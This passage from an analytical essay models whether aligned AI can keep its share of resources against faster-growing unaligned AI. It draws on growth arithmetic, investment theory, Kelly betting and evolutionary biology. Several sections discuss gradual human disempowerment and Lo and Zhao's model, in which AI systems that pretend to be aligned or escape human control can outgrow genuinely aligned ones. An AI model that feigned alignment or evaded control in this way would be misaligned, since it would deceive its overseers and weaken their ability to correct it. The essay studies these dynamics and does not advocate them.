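If each side copied everything it was willing to use from the other, they would differ only in the methods the aligned side refused, such as deceiving customers or running systems that nobody could overrule.

Copying does not stop the gap from growing if even a small part of the rival's advantage cannot be copied. In the first example, the aligned side's own productivity growth was one percentage point a year slower, and copying kept it about 10% behind. Suppose that nine-tenths of this yearly shortfall comes from ordinary technology, which it can copy, and one-tenth from methods it will not use. The ordinary part of the log productivity gap settles at 0.09, but the other part grows by 0.1 every century. The aligned side is 17% less productive than its rival after 100 years and 45% less productive after 500. It keeps falling behind unless the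 unaligned side runs out of new methods of that kind.

The aligned side's productivity penalty would stay constant if the set of forbidden methods were fixed, but it would grow if unaligned AI kept finding profitable methods that aligned AI must refuse. Whether that would happen is as important as how quickly ordinary technology spreads. Nobody has measured either for aligned and unaligned AI. The lags between open and closed developers don't count as such a measurement, because those companies mostly want the same things.

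Recent experience also suggests that capability spreads more easily than safety. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* describes GLM-5.2 as only a few months behind the leading closed models in ability but far behind them in safety. AISI met little resistance from safeguards when it tested recent open models, and anyone who downloads such a model can remove many of its safeguards. Copying could thus help unaligned AI keep up even if aligned developers had better technology.

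The aligned side risks copying misalignment along with a design. A model trained on an unaligned AI's outputs might pick up its aims as well as its skills. If the aligned side copies a factory controller without fully understanding its code, the controller might still serve its original owner.

Careful owners would take time to inspect what they copied. If copying took four months and checking took another two, the aligned side would be six months behind. At a one-year doubling time, it would have about 71% of the resources it would have had without any delay, and a 99% share would fall only to 98.6%. At a one-month doubling time, the share would fall to 61%, compared with 86% from the copying delay alone.

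## Can the aligned side keep its share by owning part of the faster side?

The aligned side could buy a stake in a faster-growing rival instead of copying it. It could hold shares in companies that unaligned AI runs, lend to those companies, or own the land they build on. It would then earn some of the faster return without running unaligned systems itself. A factory that unaligned AI operates counts toward the aligned side's resources as long as people can collect its earnings and spend them as they like.

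Suppose that people start with 99% of all resources, their own AI grows at 9% a year and unaligned AI grows at 10%. They move half of their wealth into the faster side once and leave all its earnings there. Then:

odds after t years = 99 × (½ + ½ × e^(−0.01t))

The half that the aligned side kept at home still shrinks relative to the unaligned side's resources, but the invested half grows exactly as fast as those resources. The odds therefore never fall below 49.5, half their starting value, and the aligned share never falls below 98%.

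Owning part of the faster side works much less well if people rebalance every year, moving money back to the aligned side so that exactly half of their wealth stays in the faster one. Their wealth then grows at 9.5%, which halves the gap, but the remaining gap still compounds.

| Years | Share with no stake | Half invested, rebalanced yearly | Half invested, left alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 97% | 98.4% | 98.5% |
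| 460 | 50% | 91% | 98.0% |
| 919 | 1% | 50% | 98.0% |

Cautious investors would have a reason to rebalance, because a stake in the faster side, if left alone, grows to make up most of the portfolio. In this example, the faster side accounts for 73% of people's wealth after a century and 99% after 460 years. But investors who rebalance to limit their dependence on the faster side also give up the guaranteed minimum.

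If people initially invested 10% of their wealth instead of half, they would keep at least 91% of all resources. If they invested 1%, they would keep just under half. In the long run, the aligned share equals the fraction of the faster economy that people own, because everything outside that economy becomes negligible by comparison. The example assumes that the unaligned side could invest 49.5 times its own wealth and still earn 10%, which is doubtful.

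### Fees, taxes and spending

Any yearly charge on the stake brings back a growth gap, and its effect depends on who receives the money. The table shows how long the aligned share takes to fall from 99% to 50% if people invest half their wealth in the stake and then make no changes except paying the charge. With no stake, the fall takes 460 years.

| Yearly charge on the stake | Years if people spend the money | Years if the unaligned side reinvests it |
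|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 3,900 | 674 |
| 0.25% | 1,560 | 291 |
| 0.5% | 784 | 173 |
| 1% | 460 | 108 |

The last column describes both a management fee paid to the unaligned side and a loan to unaligned AI at an interest rate below what the borrower earns. If people lent half of their wealth at 9.5% to a borrower who earned 10%, they would earn more than at home but lose their majority 287 years sooner. Their loans would be 49.5 times as large as the borrower's own wealth, so half a point of profit on the loans would add almost 25 points to the borrower's growth in the first year. On these numbers, people delay the loss of their majority only if they keep at least 85% of the extra return.

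Taxes need not reduce the aligned share if the government serves its citizens and invests the revenue. If it spends the revenue instead, the effect is the same as if the owners had spent it. Taxing capital may also drive it away. Trammell considers an investor with equal amounts in two countries who responds to a tax rise in one by making all new investments in the other. At a 5% return, the second country has twice as much of the investor's capital as the first after about a decade, and at a 100% return this takes at most a year.

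American charitable foundations generally have to spend at least 5% of their assets each year. Trammell expects this rule to matter little after full automation, when returns will probably be many times higher. But if a rival spends nothing, a 5% payout creates a five-point growth gap at any rate of return, and a 99% share falls to 50% in 92 years. Trammell's conclusion still holds if growth reaches its physical limits before the gap has compounded for long. If resources doubled every year, the share would still be about 92% after 44 years, when humanity would be using the Sun's whole output.

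### Who survives in a market

Economists have studied which investors end up with all the wealth when everyone can buy the same assets. Lawrence Blume and David Easley (1992) showed that if all investors save by the same rule, those who maximize the expected logarithm of their next-period outcomes eventually hold everything. If nobody does this, the best forecasters don't necessarily win. Sandroni (2000), in *Do Markets Favor Agents able to Make Accurate Predictions?*, extended this work by letting investors choose how much to save, and found that among equally patient investors, those who predict accurately drive out the rest.

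Blume and Easley (2006), in *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?*, extended this to investors with different degrees of patience. Their main result is that in complete markets, where people can trade a claim on every possible future event, long-run survival depends only on patience and the accuracy of beliefs, not on attitudes to risk.

In a related paper, *The Market Organism* (2006), they combine the two traits in a survival index. For a simple economy in which the same random draw repeats each period, the index is:

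survival index = ln(discount factor) − belief error

The discount factor is the weight an investor gives to next period's spending relative to this period's. The belief error is the average of ln(true probability / believed probability) over all outcomes, weighted by true probability, and is zero when the investor's beliefs are correct. An investor whose index is below the highest in the market eventually loses everything.

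Suppose each period ends in outcome A or B with equal probability. One investor knows this, while another believes A has a 60% chance. In Blume and Easley's worked example, investors divide their money between claims on A and claims on B in proportion to their beliefs. The mistaken investor's wealth relative to the other's is multiplied by 0.6/0.5, or 1.2, when A happens and by 0.4/0.5, or 0.8, when B happens. After one A and one B, it has fallen by 4%, since 1.2 × 0.8 = 0.96.

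The belief error in this case is 0.0204, equivalent to a growth gap of about two percentage points per period. If the mistaken investor started with 99% of the wealth, the two would have equal wealth after about 225 periods on average. The mistaken investor can offset the error by being more patient and reinvesting more. If the accurate investor reinvests 95% of wealth each period, the mistaken one can keep up by reinvesting 97%.

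The index doesn't include the quality of an investor's own machines. In a complete market, someone with slow machines can sell them at a price that reflects their lower return, take the loss once, and buy a share of the fast ones. Applied to AI, the theory implies that a technological disadvantage alone would not make people lose their share, but they would lose it if unaligned AI saved more or forecast better.

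This depends on every asset being for sale. Suppose insiders own a business that outsiders can't buy into. It returns 15% a year and the insiders spend a fifth of what it earns, while outsiders earn 10% elsewhere and spend nothing. The insiders' wealth grows at 12%, so they gain share even though they save less. Blume and Easley find that with incomplete markets, the best forecasters may no longer win, and attitudes to risk can affect who survives.

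The proofs in *The Market Organism* assume that total resources stay below some fixed amount, and Blume and Easley note that their conclusions may fail if resources grow too quickly. In Rebelo's model of a growing economy, described earlier, a stronger preference for steady spending slows an owner's growth, so patience and accuracy aren't the only things that matter. *Comment on If You're so Smart, Why Aren't You Rich?* (Massari, 2013) gives a counterexample to one of Blume and Easley's theorems about investors who learn. The calculation above doesn't rely on that theorem, because neither investor changes their beliefs.

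### Would today's owners stay on top?

Recent essays about AGI (AI that can do essentially all human work) contain a similar disagreement. *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI* (L Rudolf L, 2024) argues that replacing labour would entrench whoever already has power and give society less reason to care about people. A passage quoted in Astral Codex Ten's *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* describes L Rudolf L's best case as a richer, more unequal and "unprecedentedly static" Norway, with AI in place of oil.

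Trammell, who wrote "Capital in the 22nd Century" with Dwarkesh Patel, also expects capital to decide who prospers. He thinks AI would eventually give everyone with the same budget equally good investment advice, so individual brilliance would stop mattering. Besides starting rich and saving heavily, the eventual winners would need to take the right amount of risk and bind their heirs to do the same. *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (Albrecht, 2026) discusses two of the essay's claims, that labour's share of income will fall to zero and that only a global tax on capital could then prevent extreme inequality. Both claims concern inequality among people, and neither shows whether people as a group would keep their share against AI.

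In *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* (2024), Beren Millidge argues that owning capital would not keep humans in power. Before the Industrial Revolution, landowning aristocrats held most capital and controlled politics. They should have been ideally placed to finance factories and railways, yet they lost their dominance within 100 to 200 years, in many countries without violence. Millidge thinks the new forms of capital grew much faster than land, and that newcomers understood them better than landowners did.

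Commenters on Millidge's essay disputed the history. One pointed out that the heirs of European nobles are still very rich on average. Others replied that revolutions and land reforms ruined many noble families, and that only a tiny fraction of people still live like the old landowners. Both sides could be right, since a family can stay rich while its share of a growing economy collapses. The ruined families are also a poor test of passive investment, because many lost their property by force.

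Millidge's most general argument is that owners must capture all new wealth to keep their share. If even 1% goes to independent AI systems in each round of growth, the loss compounds. Owners could prevent this only by charging each AI the most it would pay for capital, and they can't know that amount when the technology is new. Feudal landlords came close to charging the maximum because they knew what a field would yield and could set the rent to match.

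The argument is right that people's share falls, but whether this matters depends on how much of the new wealth goes to AI. Suppose that people own everything at first and that all capital doubles in each round. If 1% of the new wealth from people's capital goes to AI, people's wealth grows by 99% per round, while AI's existing wealth doubles. People's share then falls by 0.5% of its value each round.

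| New wealth that leaks to AI | Doublings until people hold half | Human share after 44 doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 138 | 80% |
| 10% | 14 | 10% |
| 50% | 2.4 | 0.0003% |

Millidge guesses that existing owners capture less than half of new value in today's economy, which would make the last row the relevant one. But today the rest goes to human newcomers. If the value that existing owners failed to capture went to human founders or aligned AI, it would change which people were rich without reducing the aligned share. One commenter argued similarly that aristocrats would have nothing to fear from industrialization if the percentage of industrialists and workers devoted to enriching them matched the percentage of capital they owned. The commenter concluded that people would probably keep most capital, barring violence, if aligned AI could compete with unaligned AI.

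That reply assumes there is no growth gap, so it can't show that ownership would compensate for one. The disagreement is mainly about whether aligned AI would be good enough at spotting new investments and supervising managers. It might be good enough at both even if it were slower at designing chips or running factories.

A co-author of "Gradual Disempowerment" cited Millidge's argument in replying to Trammell that the human share of capital would by default fall to roughly zero. Millidge expects most people to live much better than today while that share declines, which he thinks could take decades or centuries.

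### Assets that nobody will sell

An index fund, which holds a small part of every company on a list, may not give people a share of whatever grows fastest. Millidge points out that such funds mostly hold established companies, while much of the growth in a technological revolution comes from new ones. New companies also may not need outside money. Many early industrialists bought one factory or mine with a small loan and paid for the rest out of profits.

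Companies already rely less on public investors than they used to. Trammell reports that private firms held 8% of American corporate capital in 2000 and 19% by 2025. Economists mainly attribute the rise to secret technology and other assets that outsiders find hard to value. Explaining its technology to the public would help a firm's competitors, so the firm sells shares to a few large investors who can examine the technology privately. Public companies that own part of a private one, as Microsoft does with OpenAI, give small investors some indirect access.

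If people can't buy the fastest-growing part of the faster economy, their share of resources still shrinks. Suppose they own every listed company, but private AI firms that start with 1% of resources grow one percentage point a year faster. Those firms would hold half of all resources in 460 years, just as if people had never invested in the listed companies. Trammell suggests making it easier for firms to go public and letting banks invest small savers' deposits more freely. Neither would help with an unaligned AI that didn't need to raise money.

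Many people also have little to invest. The richest 1% of American households own 54% of household-held public stock, and the poorest half own 1%. The poorest half hold about half their wealth in real estate, typically their own homes, which Trammell expects to benefit little from automation. The aligned side could therefore keep its share while most people owned almost none of it. *Controlling the capital after AGI* (Trammell and Ho, 2026) compares proposals for sharing the gains with everyone, but leaves aside how governments would raise the revenue.

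Land has the advantage that nobody can make much more of it, and the price of a typical American house currently buys more than 400 acres of pasture in Montana. Owners of natural resources now receive only about 5% of world income, and Trammell thinks this share may stay low for a long time. It would presumably approach 100% once solar panels and robot factories had filled the available space. A landowner might therefore fall behind for most of the growth period and recover near its end, if others still honored the title to the land.

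### Dilution

A company can reduce outsiders' ownership without buying or stealing their shares, by issuing new shares to insiders at less than their value. Each existing share then represents a smaller part of the company. Suppose people own 98% of the faster economy, and its managers give themselves new shares equal to 1% of the total every year. People's stake falls to 50% in about 68 years. Issuing shares at their full price doesn't harm existing owners in this way, because the money the company receives makes up for their smaller percentage.

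The law can give existing owners a right to buy their proportion of any new shares, but managers have other ways to take value from them. They could sell the company's inventions cheaply to a second company they own outright, or overpay that company for computing. Outsiders can stop this only if they notice it. *Keeping Capital is the Challenge* argues that capital will keep its value after AGI only as long as reliable information remains available. An investor who relied on accounts prepared by unaligned AI would have trouble telling whether low profits came from a poor year or from theft.

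Millidge also expects founders to get better terms than investors when a new technology appears, because many people have money but few have the necessary skills. The founders' larger share would then be set in the original contract, so investors could not complain of dilution.

### Who would enforce the claim?

Shares are worth something only if a court recognises them and someone enforces its orders. One commenter on Millidge's essay asked why a very powerful AI would keep a system of property rights it disliked, especially since current law doesn't let AI own property. Another thought armies and police forces would probably build powerful AI to defend the existing system. Unaligned AI might also respect property for its own reasons, if it had many dealings with other AIs that relied on the same courts.

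Investment can weaken enforcement because it moves factories and computers to wherever returns are highest. Trammell notes that automated factories would not need a local workforce and might operate in international waters or outer space. He warns that the country that attracted the most capital could soon outgrow the rest of the world combined and threaten anyone who tried to impose sanctions on it.

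Even a small annual risk of losing everything becomes serious over long periods. If the faster side has a 1% chance each year of refusing to honour outside claims, the chance that it does so within a century is 63%. The annual risk would probably rise, because the claims would grow while their owners became less able to enforce them.

### Income without control

An owner can receive a company's profits and still have little say in what it does, so people could lose practical control of AI-run companies long before they lost legal ownership. Shareholders spread their money across many companies and know much less about each one than its managers do. Millidge thinks their power is mostly limited to preventing the worst abuses, and that it would shrink further if the managers were AI systems that thought faster and coordinated more easily.

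In the earlier online discussion of gradual disempowerment, the commenter who expected a one-time alignment tax was less worried. They argued that handing decisions to AI is fine as long as people ultimately decide how to spend the profits, and that shareholders and directors would vote to keep their power. But the commenter assumed that alignment had been solved. If the AI managers are unaligned, people might receive every dividend and still be unable to stop a factory from polluting a river or making weapons.

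If the shares in the original example measure who runs the resources instead of who owns them, investing makes people lose their share much sooner. Before people invest, unaligned AI runs 1% of all resources. Once they have invested half of their wealth in it, it runs 50.5%, although they still own 99%. After 460 years it runs 99%, compared with 50% if they had not invested.

Buying existing shares may have a smaller effect than buying new ones, because the money goes to the previous owner, not the company. It can still finance unaligned AI if the seller is an insider who reinvests the money. And if the purchase pushes up the share price, the company can raise new money on better terms.

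Each investor also has an incentive to ignore the effect on control. Someone who owns a millionth of the aligned side's wealth receives the whole extra return on their investment, while everyone shares the loss of control it causes. To avoid that loss, people would have to agree not to invest, and anyone who broke the agreement would grow richer than those who kept it.

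## Which growth rate counts when shocks are large?

When growth fluctuates, the side with the higher average growth rate can still lose resource share. Suppose good and bad years are equally likely. A bold strategy multiplies a side's resources by 1.6 in a good year and by 0.7 in a bad one, while a cautious strategy multiplies them by 1.1 every year. The bold side's growth averages 15% a year, compared with 10% for the cautious side. Yet over one good year and one bad one, the bold side gains only 12% (1.6 × 0.7 = 1.12), while the cautious side gains 21%.

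After a century with 50 good years, the bold side has 289 times its starting resources and the cautious side has about 13,800 times. The bold side's expected resources are much larger, about 1.2 million times the start, because a few extremely lucky histories raise the average. The bold side's chance of being ahead falls from 41% after 20 years to 18% after 100 and 2% after 500.

Expected log growth, the average of the natural logarithm of the yearly growth factor, decides this contest. It is 0.057 for the bold strategy and 0.095 for the cautious one. Growth factors multiply from year to year, so their logarithms add, and over many years the sum of the logarithms divided by the number of years settles near expected log growth. When growth is steady, expected log growth equals the continuous growth rate in the earlier formulas.

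*A New Interpretation of Information Rate* (Kelly, 1956) derives how much a gambler should bet when he receives unreliable tips by wire and can bet at even odds. If 60% of the tips are right, betting everything raises his expected money by 20% per bet, but his chance of having any left after 20 bets is about one in 27,000. Betting a fifth of his money each time gives the highest expected log growth, about 2% per bet. Kelly showed that a gambler who does this will, with probability one, eventually get ahead of anyone who bets a different fixed fraction, and stay ahead. *Asymptotic Optimality and Asymptotic Equipartition Properties of Log-Optimum Investment* (1988) extends the case for maximising expected log return to investments whose returns can follow any random process.

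The rule comes from compounding, not from how much the gambler values money. Kelly notes that if the gambler could bet only one dollar a week and never reinvest the winnings, the ordinary average would be the right measure to use.

### When caution beats speed

Biologists reached the same conclusion about species in changeable environments. Lewontin and Cohen (1969), in *On Population Growth in a Randomly Varying Environment*, showed that a population's expected size can grow without limit while its chance of extinction approaches certainty. *A new long-term measure of sustainable growth under uncertainty* gives the example of desert plants, which keep some seeds dormant even in favourable conditions. If a sprouting seed leaves five seeds in a wet year and none in a drought, a plant that sprouts all its seeds has the highest average growth but dies out in the first drought. If droughts come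 one year in five, long-run growth is highest when a quarter of the seeds stay dormant. The plant's numbers then quadruple in wet years and fall to a quarter in droughts, which works out to long-run growth of about 2.3-fold a year.

For smaller fluctuations, Autzen and Okasha (2022) explain in *On geometric mean fitness* that long-run growth is roughly the average rate minus a penalty that rises with the variance. When yearly growth factors stay close to one, the penalty is about half the variance. An aligned side with perfectly steady growth could therefore grow one percentage point slower on average and still keep up with an unaligned side whose growth had a standard deviation of about 14 points.

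Rare disasters can matter more than ordinary fluctuations. If a shock arrives with probability p each year, the aligned side gains share in the long run when:

p × ln(fraction aligned side keeps / fraction unaligned side keeps) > (1 − p) × growth gap in normal years

The table assumes the aligned side keeps 80% of its resources in a shock. It shows how little the unaligned side must keep for the two to grow equally fast over the long run.

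| Growth gap in normal years | Shock every 50 years on average | Shock every 10 years on average |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 49% | 73% |
| 2 points | 30% | 67% |
| 5 points | 7% | 51% |
| 10 points | 0.6% | 33% |

Shocks can easily offset a small gap in growth rates if they hurt the unaligned side much more than the aligned side. For example, customers might abandon the unaligned side after a scandal, or courts might seize its assets. But both sides may rely on the same chips and power grids, so a shortage of chips or electricity could hurt them equally.

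The benefit of caution also depends on whether a side's members have bad years at the same time. If a thousand developers all followed the bold strategy but had independent luck, most would have fallen behind a cautious developer after 20 years. The group as a whole, though, would hold about 16 times what it started with, compared with 6.7 times for a cautious group, because the lucky developers would more than make up for the rest. If all thousand ran the same model and a flaw in it ruined them in the same years, they would lose this protection.

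### Alignment as insurance

Andrew Lo and Chaoyi Zhao apply this reasoning to AI in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, a preprint that extends the evolutionary model from *The Origin of Behavior* (Brennan and Lo, 2011). Copies of one AI system share weights, data and infrastructure, so one failure can affect all of them. Afterwards they may need people to repair and restart them. If people prefer to restore systems that have helped them, a system that helps people improves its chances of recovering from such a failure.

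Lo and Zhao call a copy aligned if it spends some of its resources on a service to humans, and self-directed if it spends them all on replicating itself. They define alignment by behaviour, so an AI that wanted only paperclips but maintained hospitals to earn human support would count as aligned in their model. It would be unaligned under the definition based on who controls an AI's gains.

A lineage is a group of copies with the same inherited policy, which sets the fraction f that act in the aligned way. Each generation is one cycle of training and deployment, lasting about three months to a year. In a normal generation, a self-directed copy leaves m copies and an aligned one leaves m × (1 − c), where c is the fraction by which alignment reduces the number of copies left. With probability p, a shock hits every copy instead. People then restore each aligned copy with probability s and each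 self-directed one with probability 1 − s. Copies may also have some ability to restore themselves, and people may reward copies in normal generations.

Theorem 1 of the paper gives the value of f that produces the fastest long-run growth. If people treat both kinds of copy alike, so that s is one half, the best f is zero because alignment has a cost and earns nothing extra. If people target rewards well enough to cover that cost in normal generations, the best f is one. At 90% accuracy, aligned copies receive a reward 80 percentage points more often than self-directed ones, so a cost of 10% of a copy's normal output requires a reward worth at least 12.5% of that output.

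When rewards fall short of the cost, a mixture can grow fastest. With perfect targeting, no rewards and no self-restoration, a lineage's expected log growth is:

p × ln(f × copies left by each restored copy) + (1 − p) × ln(m × (1 − c × f))

Raising f, the share of copies that are aligned, helps in a shock and hurts in normal times. The two effects balance when f = p/c. If p exceeds c, the best f is one. With a 5% chance of a shock (p = 0.05) and a 10% cost (c = 0.1), half of the copies should be aligned. The table compares a lineage with this split to others and gives their output as a percentage of the highest possible in each situation.

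| Aligned fraction | Output in a normal generation | Output in a shock | Long-run growth compared with the best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 0% | dies out at the first shock |
| 25% | 97.5% | 25% | 1.0 point slower per generation |
| 50% | 95% | 50% | fastest |
| 100% | 90% | 100% | 1.7 points slower per generation |

This one half describes how a successful lineage behaves. It doesn't mean that people would keep half of all resources.

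### How the insurance fails

Less accurate targeting reduces the incentive to align, because people then restore self-directed copies too. In the example, the best aligned fraction falls from 50% to 18% when accuracy falls to 80%, and to zero at about 74%. Self-restoration also weakens this incentive. Even with perfect targeting, the best fraction reaches zero once copies can restore themselves about 53% as well as people can. If shocks arrive in only 2% of generations, the best fraction is at most 20%, and it reaches zero when self-restoration is a fifth as effective as human help.

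A lineage could also put resources into improving its own recovery. Lo and Zhao find that once this investment gives more protection than alignment does for the same resources, the fastest-growing lineage drops alignment completely. A growing AI population can have the same effect without any new technology, because people must divide a limited repair capacity among more copies.

People may also stop targeting their help, because checking which systems deserve it takes effort. If people who don't check receive the same services, they do better than people who check, and checking dies out in the model. Real governments could pay for inspections out of taxes, but the model's inherited human behaviour doesn't include this.

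A further assumption is that copies in a lineage choose their actions independently, so a lineage can be half aligned. If every copy instead takes the same action in each generation, the best lineage is either fully aligned or fully self-directed. In the example with perfect targeting, full alignment then wins only if self-restoration is less than about 16% as effective as human help.

Lo and Zhao tested how often selection would favour enough alignment to keep the human population from shrinking as AI became abundant. They drew 400,000 combinations of shock probability (0.1% to 5%), alignment cost (2% to 50%), targeting accuracy (a wide range) and required aligned fraction (10% to 90%), assuming no rewards and no self-restoration. Selection favoured some alignment in about 8% of the combinations, but enough in only 2.4%.

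Nobody knows how likely each combination is, so the 2.4% is not a probability that people will survive. We have no record of failures like the model's shocks from which to estimate how often they happen. The result is also very sensitive to the ranges. Making all four ranges more favourable raised the figure to 99.7%. With the original ranges, a reward worth 20% of normal output raised it to 36.4%, but self-restoration only a tenth as effective as human help eliminated alignment in 95% of combinations.

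Lo and Zhao present their thresholds as theoretical conditions, not forecasts. They specify AI's effect on human population growth directly instead of deriving it from an economy, and they leave out the companies that decide which systems to build. The AI systems in their model also don't anticipate how people will respond to them. The most useful result for the resource share is probably the qualitative one, that alignment can make up for the growth it sacrifices if people help aligned systems much more than others when help matters most.

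### How long selection takes

The fastest-growing type can take a long time to win. If it starts with fewer copies than a rival, Lo and Zhao prove that the expected number of generations until it draws level is at least:

ln(rival's copies / its own copies) / difference in expected log growth

This is the earlier formula for two steadily growing sides, except that with random shocks it gives a minimum. In the example, a half-aligned lineage that starts at odds of 1 to 99 against a fully aligned one needs at least 275 generations on average.

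The simulations began with a population in which penalties and rewards had already favoured aligned behaviour for 40 generations. Both were then removed, which left targeted restoration as the only incentive to align. Depending on the case, the average aligned fraction took a median of 600 to 2,200 generations to come within five percentage points of its long-run value. At six months per generation, that is 300 to 1,100 years.

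The delay could mislead people who watched only the early results. During the first 50 generations, the average aligned fraction was at least 87% in all three cases, although selection was moving it toward 48%, 38% and 20%. Without any targeting, the decline would be much faster. If fully aligned copies reproduced 5% less per generation than self-directed ones, the ratio of aligned to self-directed copies would fall by about 92% in 50 generations.

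### Noise that hides the gap

Random fluctuations make a small growth gap hard to see, even if the gap is constant. Suppose the aligned side loses ground by 1% per period on average, while luck moves the ratio of the two sides' resources up or down with a standard deviation of 10% per period. After n periods, the gap adds up to n × 1%, but the standard deviation of the total grows only to √n × 10% because good and bad luck partly cancel.

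The table gives both in natural-log units. The last column is the chance that the aligned side's odds are higher than when it started.

| Periods | Effect of the gap | Standard deviation of luck | Chance the odds have risen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 46% |
| 25 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 31% |
| 100 | 1 | 1 | 16% |
| 400 | 4 | 2 | 2% |

The cumulative gap equals one standard deviation after 100 periods and two after 400. If the gap per period were half as large, reaching each level would take four times as long. Even after a century of yearly data, an observer might reasonably conclude that alignment had no effect on growth, or a positive one.

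More frequent measurements don't solve the problem, because monthly figures for the same century add up to the same total change. Comparing many pairs of similar companies, one aligned and one unaligned, would help more. With 100 pairs whose luck was independent, the average gap would reach two standard deviations after four periods. A recession or a new technology that affected all the unaligned companies at once would make this comparison less reliable.

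Shocks also make the date of a decisive loss uncertain. Without them, a one-point gap in yearly growth would reduce an aligned share from 99% to 50% in 460 years. If the gap varies with a yearly standard deviation of 10 points, the share in that year has about a two-thirds chance of being between 10% and 90%.

Higher expected log growth does not guarantee success within any particular period. Autzen and Okasha discuss an example by the biologist Lande in which, for a long time, the type with the better long-run rate has a significant chance of being close to zero. In small populations it may never recover. *Geometric‐Mean Fitness Does Not Correspond to Long‐Term Survival Probability* cites a study in which a difference of about 0.01 in typical growth no longer predicted which type was more likely to take over a population of around 100. An aligned side made up of a few large companies could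 similarly go bankrupt before it benefited from its caution.

### When recklessness harms everyone

Caution protects the aligned share only if careless competitors bear more of the damage than careful ones. Suppose the unaligned side grows one percentage point a year faster because it skips safety tests, and its accidents destroy half of everybody's resources about once every 50 years. Each accident halves both sides, so their ratio stays the same. The aligned share still falls from 99% to 50% in about 460 years, as it would without accidents.

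Skipping the tests slows the unaligned side's own growth. The resulting accidents reduce both sides' expected log growth by about 1.4 points a year, which is more than the unaligned side gains by skipping the tests. It would do better to run them if it wanted as many resources as possible, but it would have a reason to keep skipping them if it cared only about its share.

The resource share is a particularly poor guide when an accident could destroy everything. If the chance of such an accident is 1% a year, both sides have only about a 1% chance of lasting 460 years. In the histories where they do, the reckless side holds half of all resources, so its strategy would look successful to anyone who studied only those histories.

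Benefits shared equally by all AI systems don't protect the aligned ones either. In Lo and Zhao's model, aligned systems may help people prosper and so increase the help available to all AI, but self-directed systems gain as much as aligned ones. Similarly, a government that rescued every developer after a crash, whatever the cause, would give developers no reason to be careful.

Penalizing the unaligned side for accidents caused by its recklessness could restore the balance. With a one-percentage-point gap in growth rates and an accident every 50 years, each penalty would have to take an additional 39% of that side's remaining resources. If investigators could prove responsibility for only half of the accidents, the penalty in those cases would have to be about 62%.

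Severe penalties can also encourage evasion. Lo and Zhao consider a case without shocks in which alignment reduces the number of copies a system leaves by 10%, pretending to be aligned reduces it by 15%, and escaping human control reduces it by 20%. People misjudge one system in ten. Genuinely aligned systems grow fastest only if the penalty removes between about 12% and 56% of the copies that a system judged self-directed would otherwise leave. A smaller penalty lets self-directed systems grow fastest. If the penalty is larger, pretenders grow fastest, because people sometimes penalize aligned systems by mistake but never penalize successful pretenders.

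## Can the slower side hold a stable share?

A growth gap doesn't have to eliminate the slower side if the gap changes with the shares themselves. Suppose that unaligned AI always grows at 10% a year. Aligned AI has a fixed disadvantage of two percentage points, but it also gains ten points multiplied by the unaligned share, perhaps because it sells something the unaligned side needs and can't make. Then, in percentage points:

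aligned growth − unaligned growth = −2 + 10 × unaligned share

When unaligned AI holds 20% of all resources, the two terms cancel and both sides grow at 10%, so the aligned share stays at 80%. If the aligned share is above 80%, the benefit is too small to offset the disadvantage, and the share falls. If it is below 80%, it rises. The table compares this with a constant two-point gap.

| Years | Constant gap, starting at 99% | With the benefit, starting at 99% | With the benefit, starting at 50% |
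|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99% | 99% | 50% |
| 100 | 93% | 95% | 76% |
| 200 | 64% | 86% | 79% |
| 300 | 20% | 82% | 80% |
| 460 | 1% | 80% | 80% |

Biologists call this frequency-dependent selection, because a type's growth depends on how common it is. The BEACON Center, which studies evolution, gives the example of harmless animals that copy the warning colours of poisonous ones. Mimicry works only while mimics are rare, because predators that meet too many of them stop being fooled. Unaligned AI that posed as aligned might face a similar limit if customers stopped trusting any system that claimed to be safe, although aligned systems would lose customers too.

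A stable balance requires each side to grow faster than the other when it holds very few of the resources. In the example, aligned AI leads by eight points when it has almost no resources, and unaligned AI leads by two when it has almost none. The aligned share settles at 1 − (fixed disadvantage / maximum benefit), which is 80% here. A disadvantage of five points would lower it to 50%, and one of ten points or more would leave aligned AI with no stable share.

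### How a slower bacterium survived

Richard Lenski's laboratory has run an evolution experiment with the gut bacterium *E. coli* since 1988. Every day, researchers move about 1% of each of twelve populations into fresh liquid containing a little glucose. In one population, two types emerged, called L and S after the large and small colonies they form, and coexisted for more than 14,000 generations, or nearly six years. Rozen and Lenski found that L grew about 20% faster on fresh glucose. If only this difference had mattered, S would have fallen from half of the population to about 1% within a week.

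*Coexisting ecotypes in long-term evolution emerged from interacting trade-offs* (Mukherjee, Ealy and colleagues, 2023) explains why S survived. L's faster growth relies on fermentation, which releases acetate that bacteria can also eat. But fast growers take longer to switch to acetate once the glucose runs out, so S starts eating it first. The more common L is, the more acetate it leaves for S. When L is rare, there is little acetate, and L benefits from its speed on glucose.

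Mukherjee and colleagues mixed L and S in ratios of 10 to 1, 1 to 1 and 1 to 10, and the two types reached stable coexistence from every starting ratio. When they added plenty of acetate each day, S no longer depended on L to produce it, and L died out. L also died out when they replaced glucose with glycerol, on which the bacteria release no acetate and L grows more slowly than S. Coexistence therefore depended on the environment as well as on the two types.

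Such coexistence seems to be common in this experiment. Good, McDonald and colleagues (2017), in *The Dynamics of Molecular Evolution Over 60,000 Generations*, sequenced DNA from all twelve populations at 500-generation intervals. Markov (2017), describing the results in *Evolution in an unchanging environment*, reports that at least nine populations split into groups that interacted without displacing each other. *Correlated Allele Frequency Changes Reveal Clonal Structure and Selection* reports that in some populations the groups coexisted for over 10,000 generations while new mutations kept spreading within each one.

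Coexistence can last a long time without being permanent. *Adaptation, clonal interference, and frequency-dependent interactions in a long-term evolution experiment* (2015) describes two lineages that coexisted for more than 6,000 generations before one died out. A stable share could also shift as technology changed. In the first example, if new inventions raised the aligned side's fixed disadvantage from two points to six, its stable share would fall from 80% to 40%.

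A type's advantage can also shrink as the type spreads, without reversing. Ascensao, Abedi and colleagues (2026), in *Frequency-dependent fitness effects are ubiquitous*, found frequency dependence in about 80% of the pairs of *E. coli* strains they tested. In most cases, a mutant's advantage declined as the mutant became more common, partly because fast growers use up the food sooner when they dominate a culture. This leaves less time for differences in growth to accumulate.

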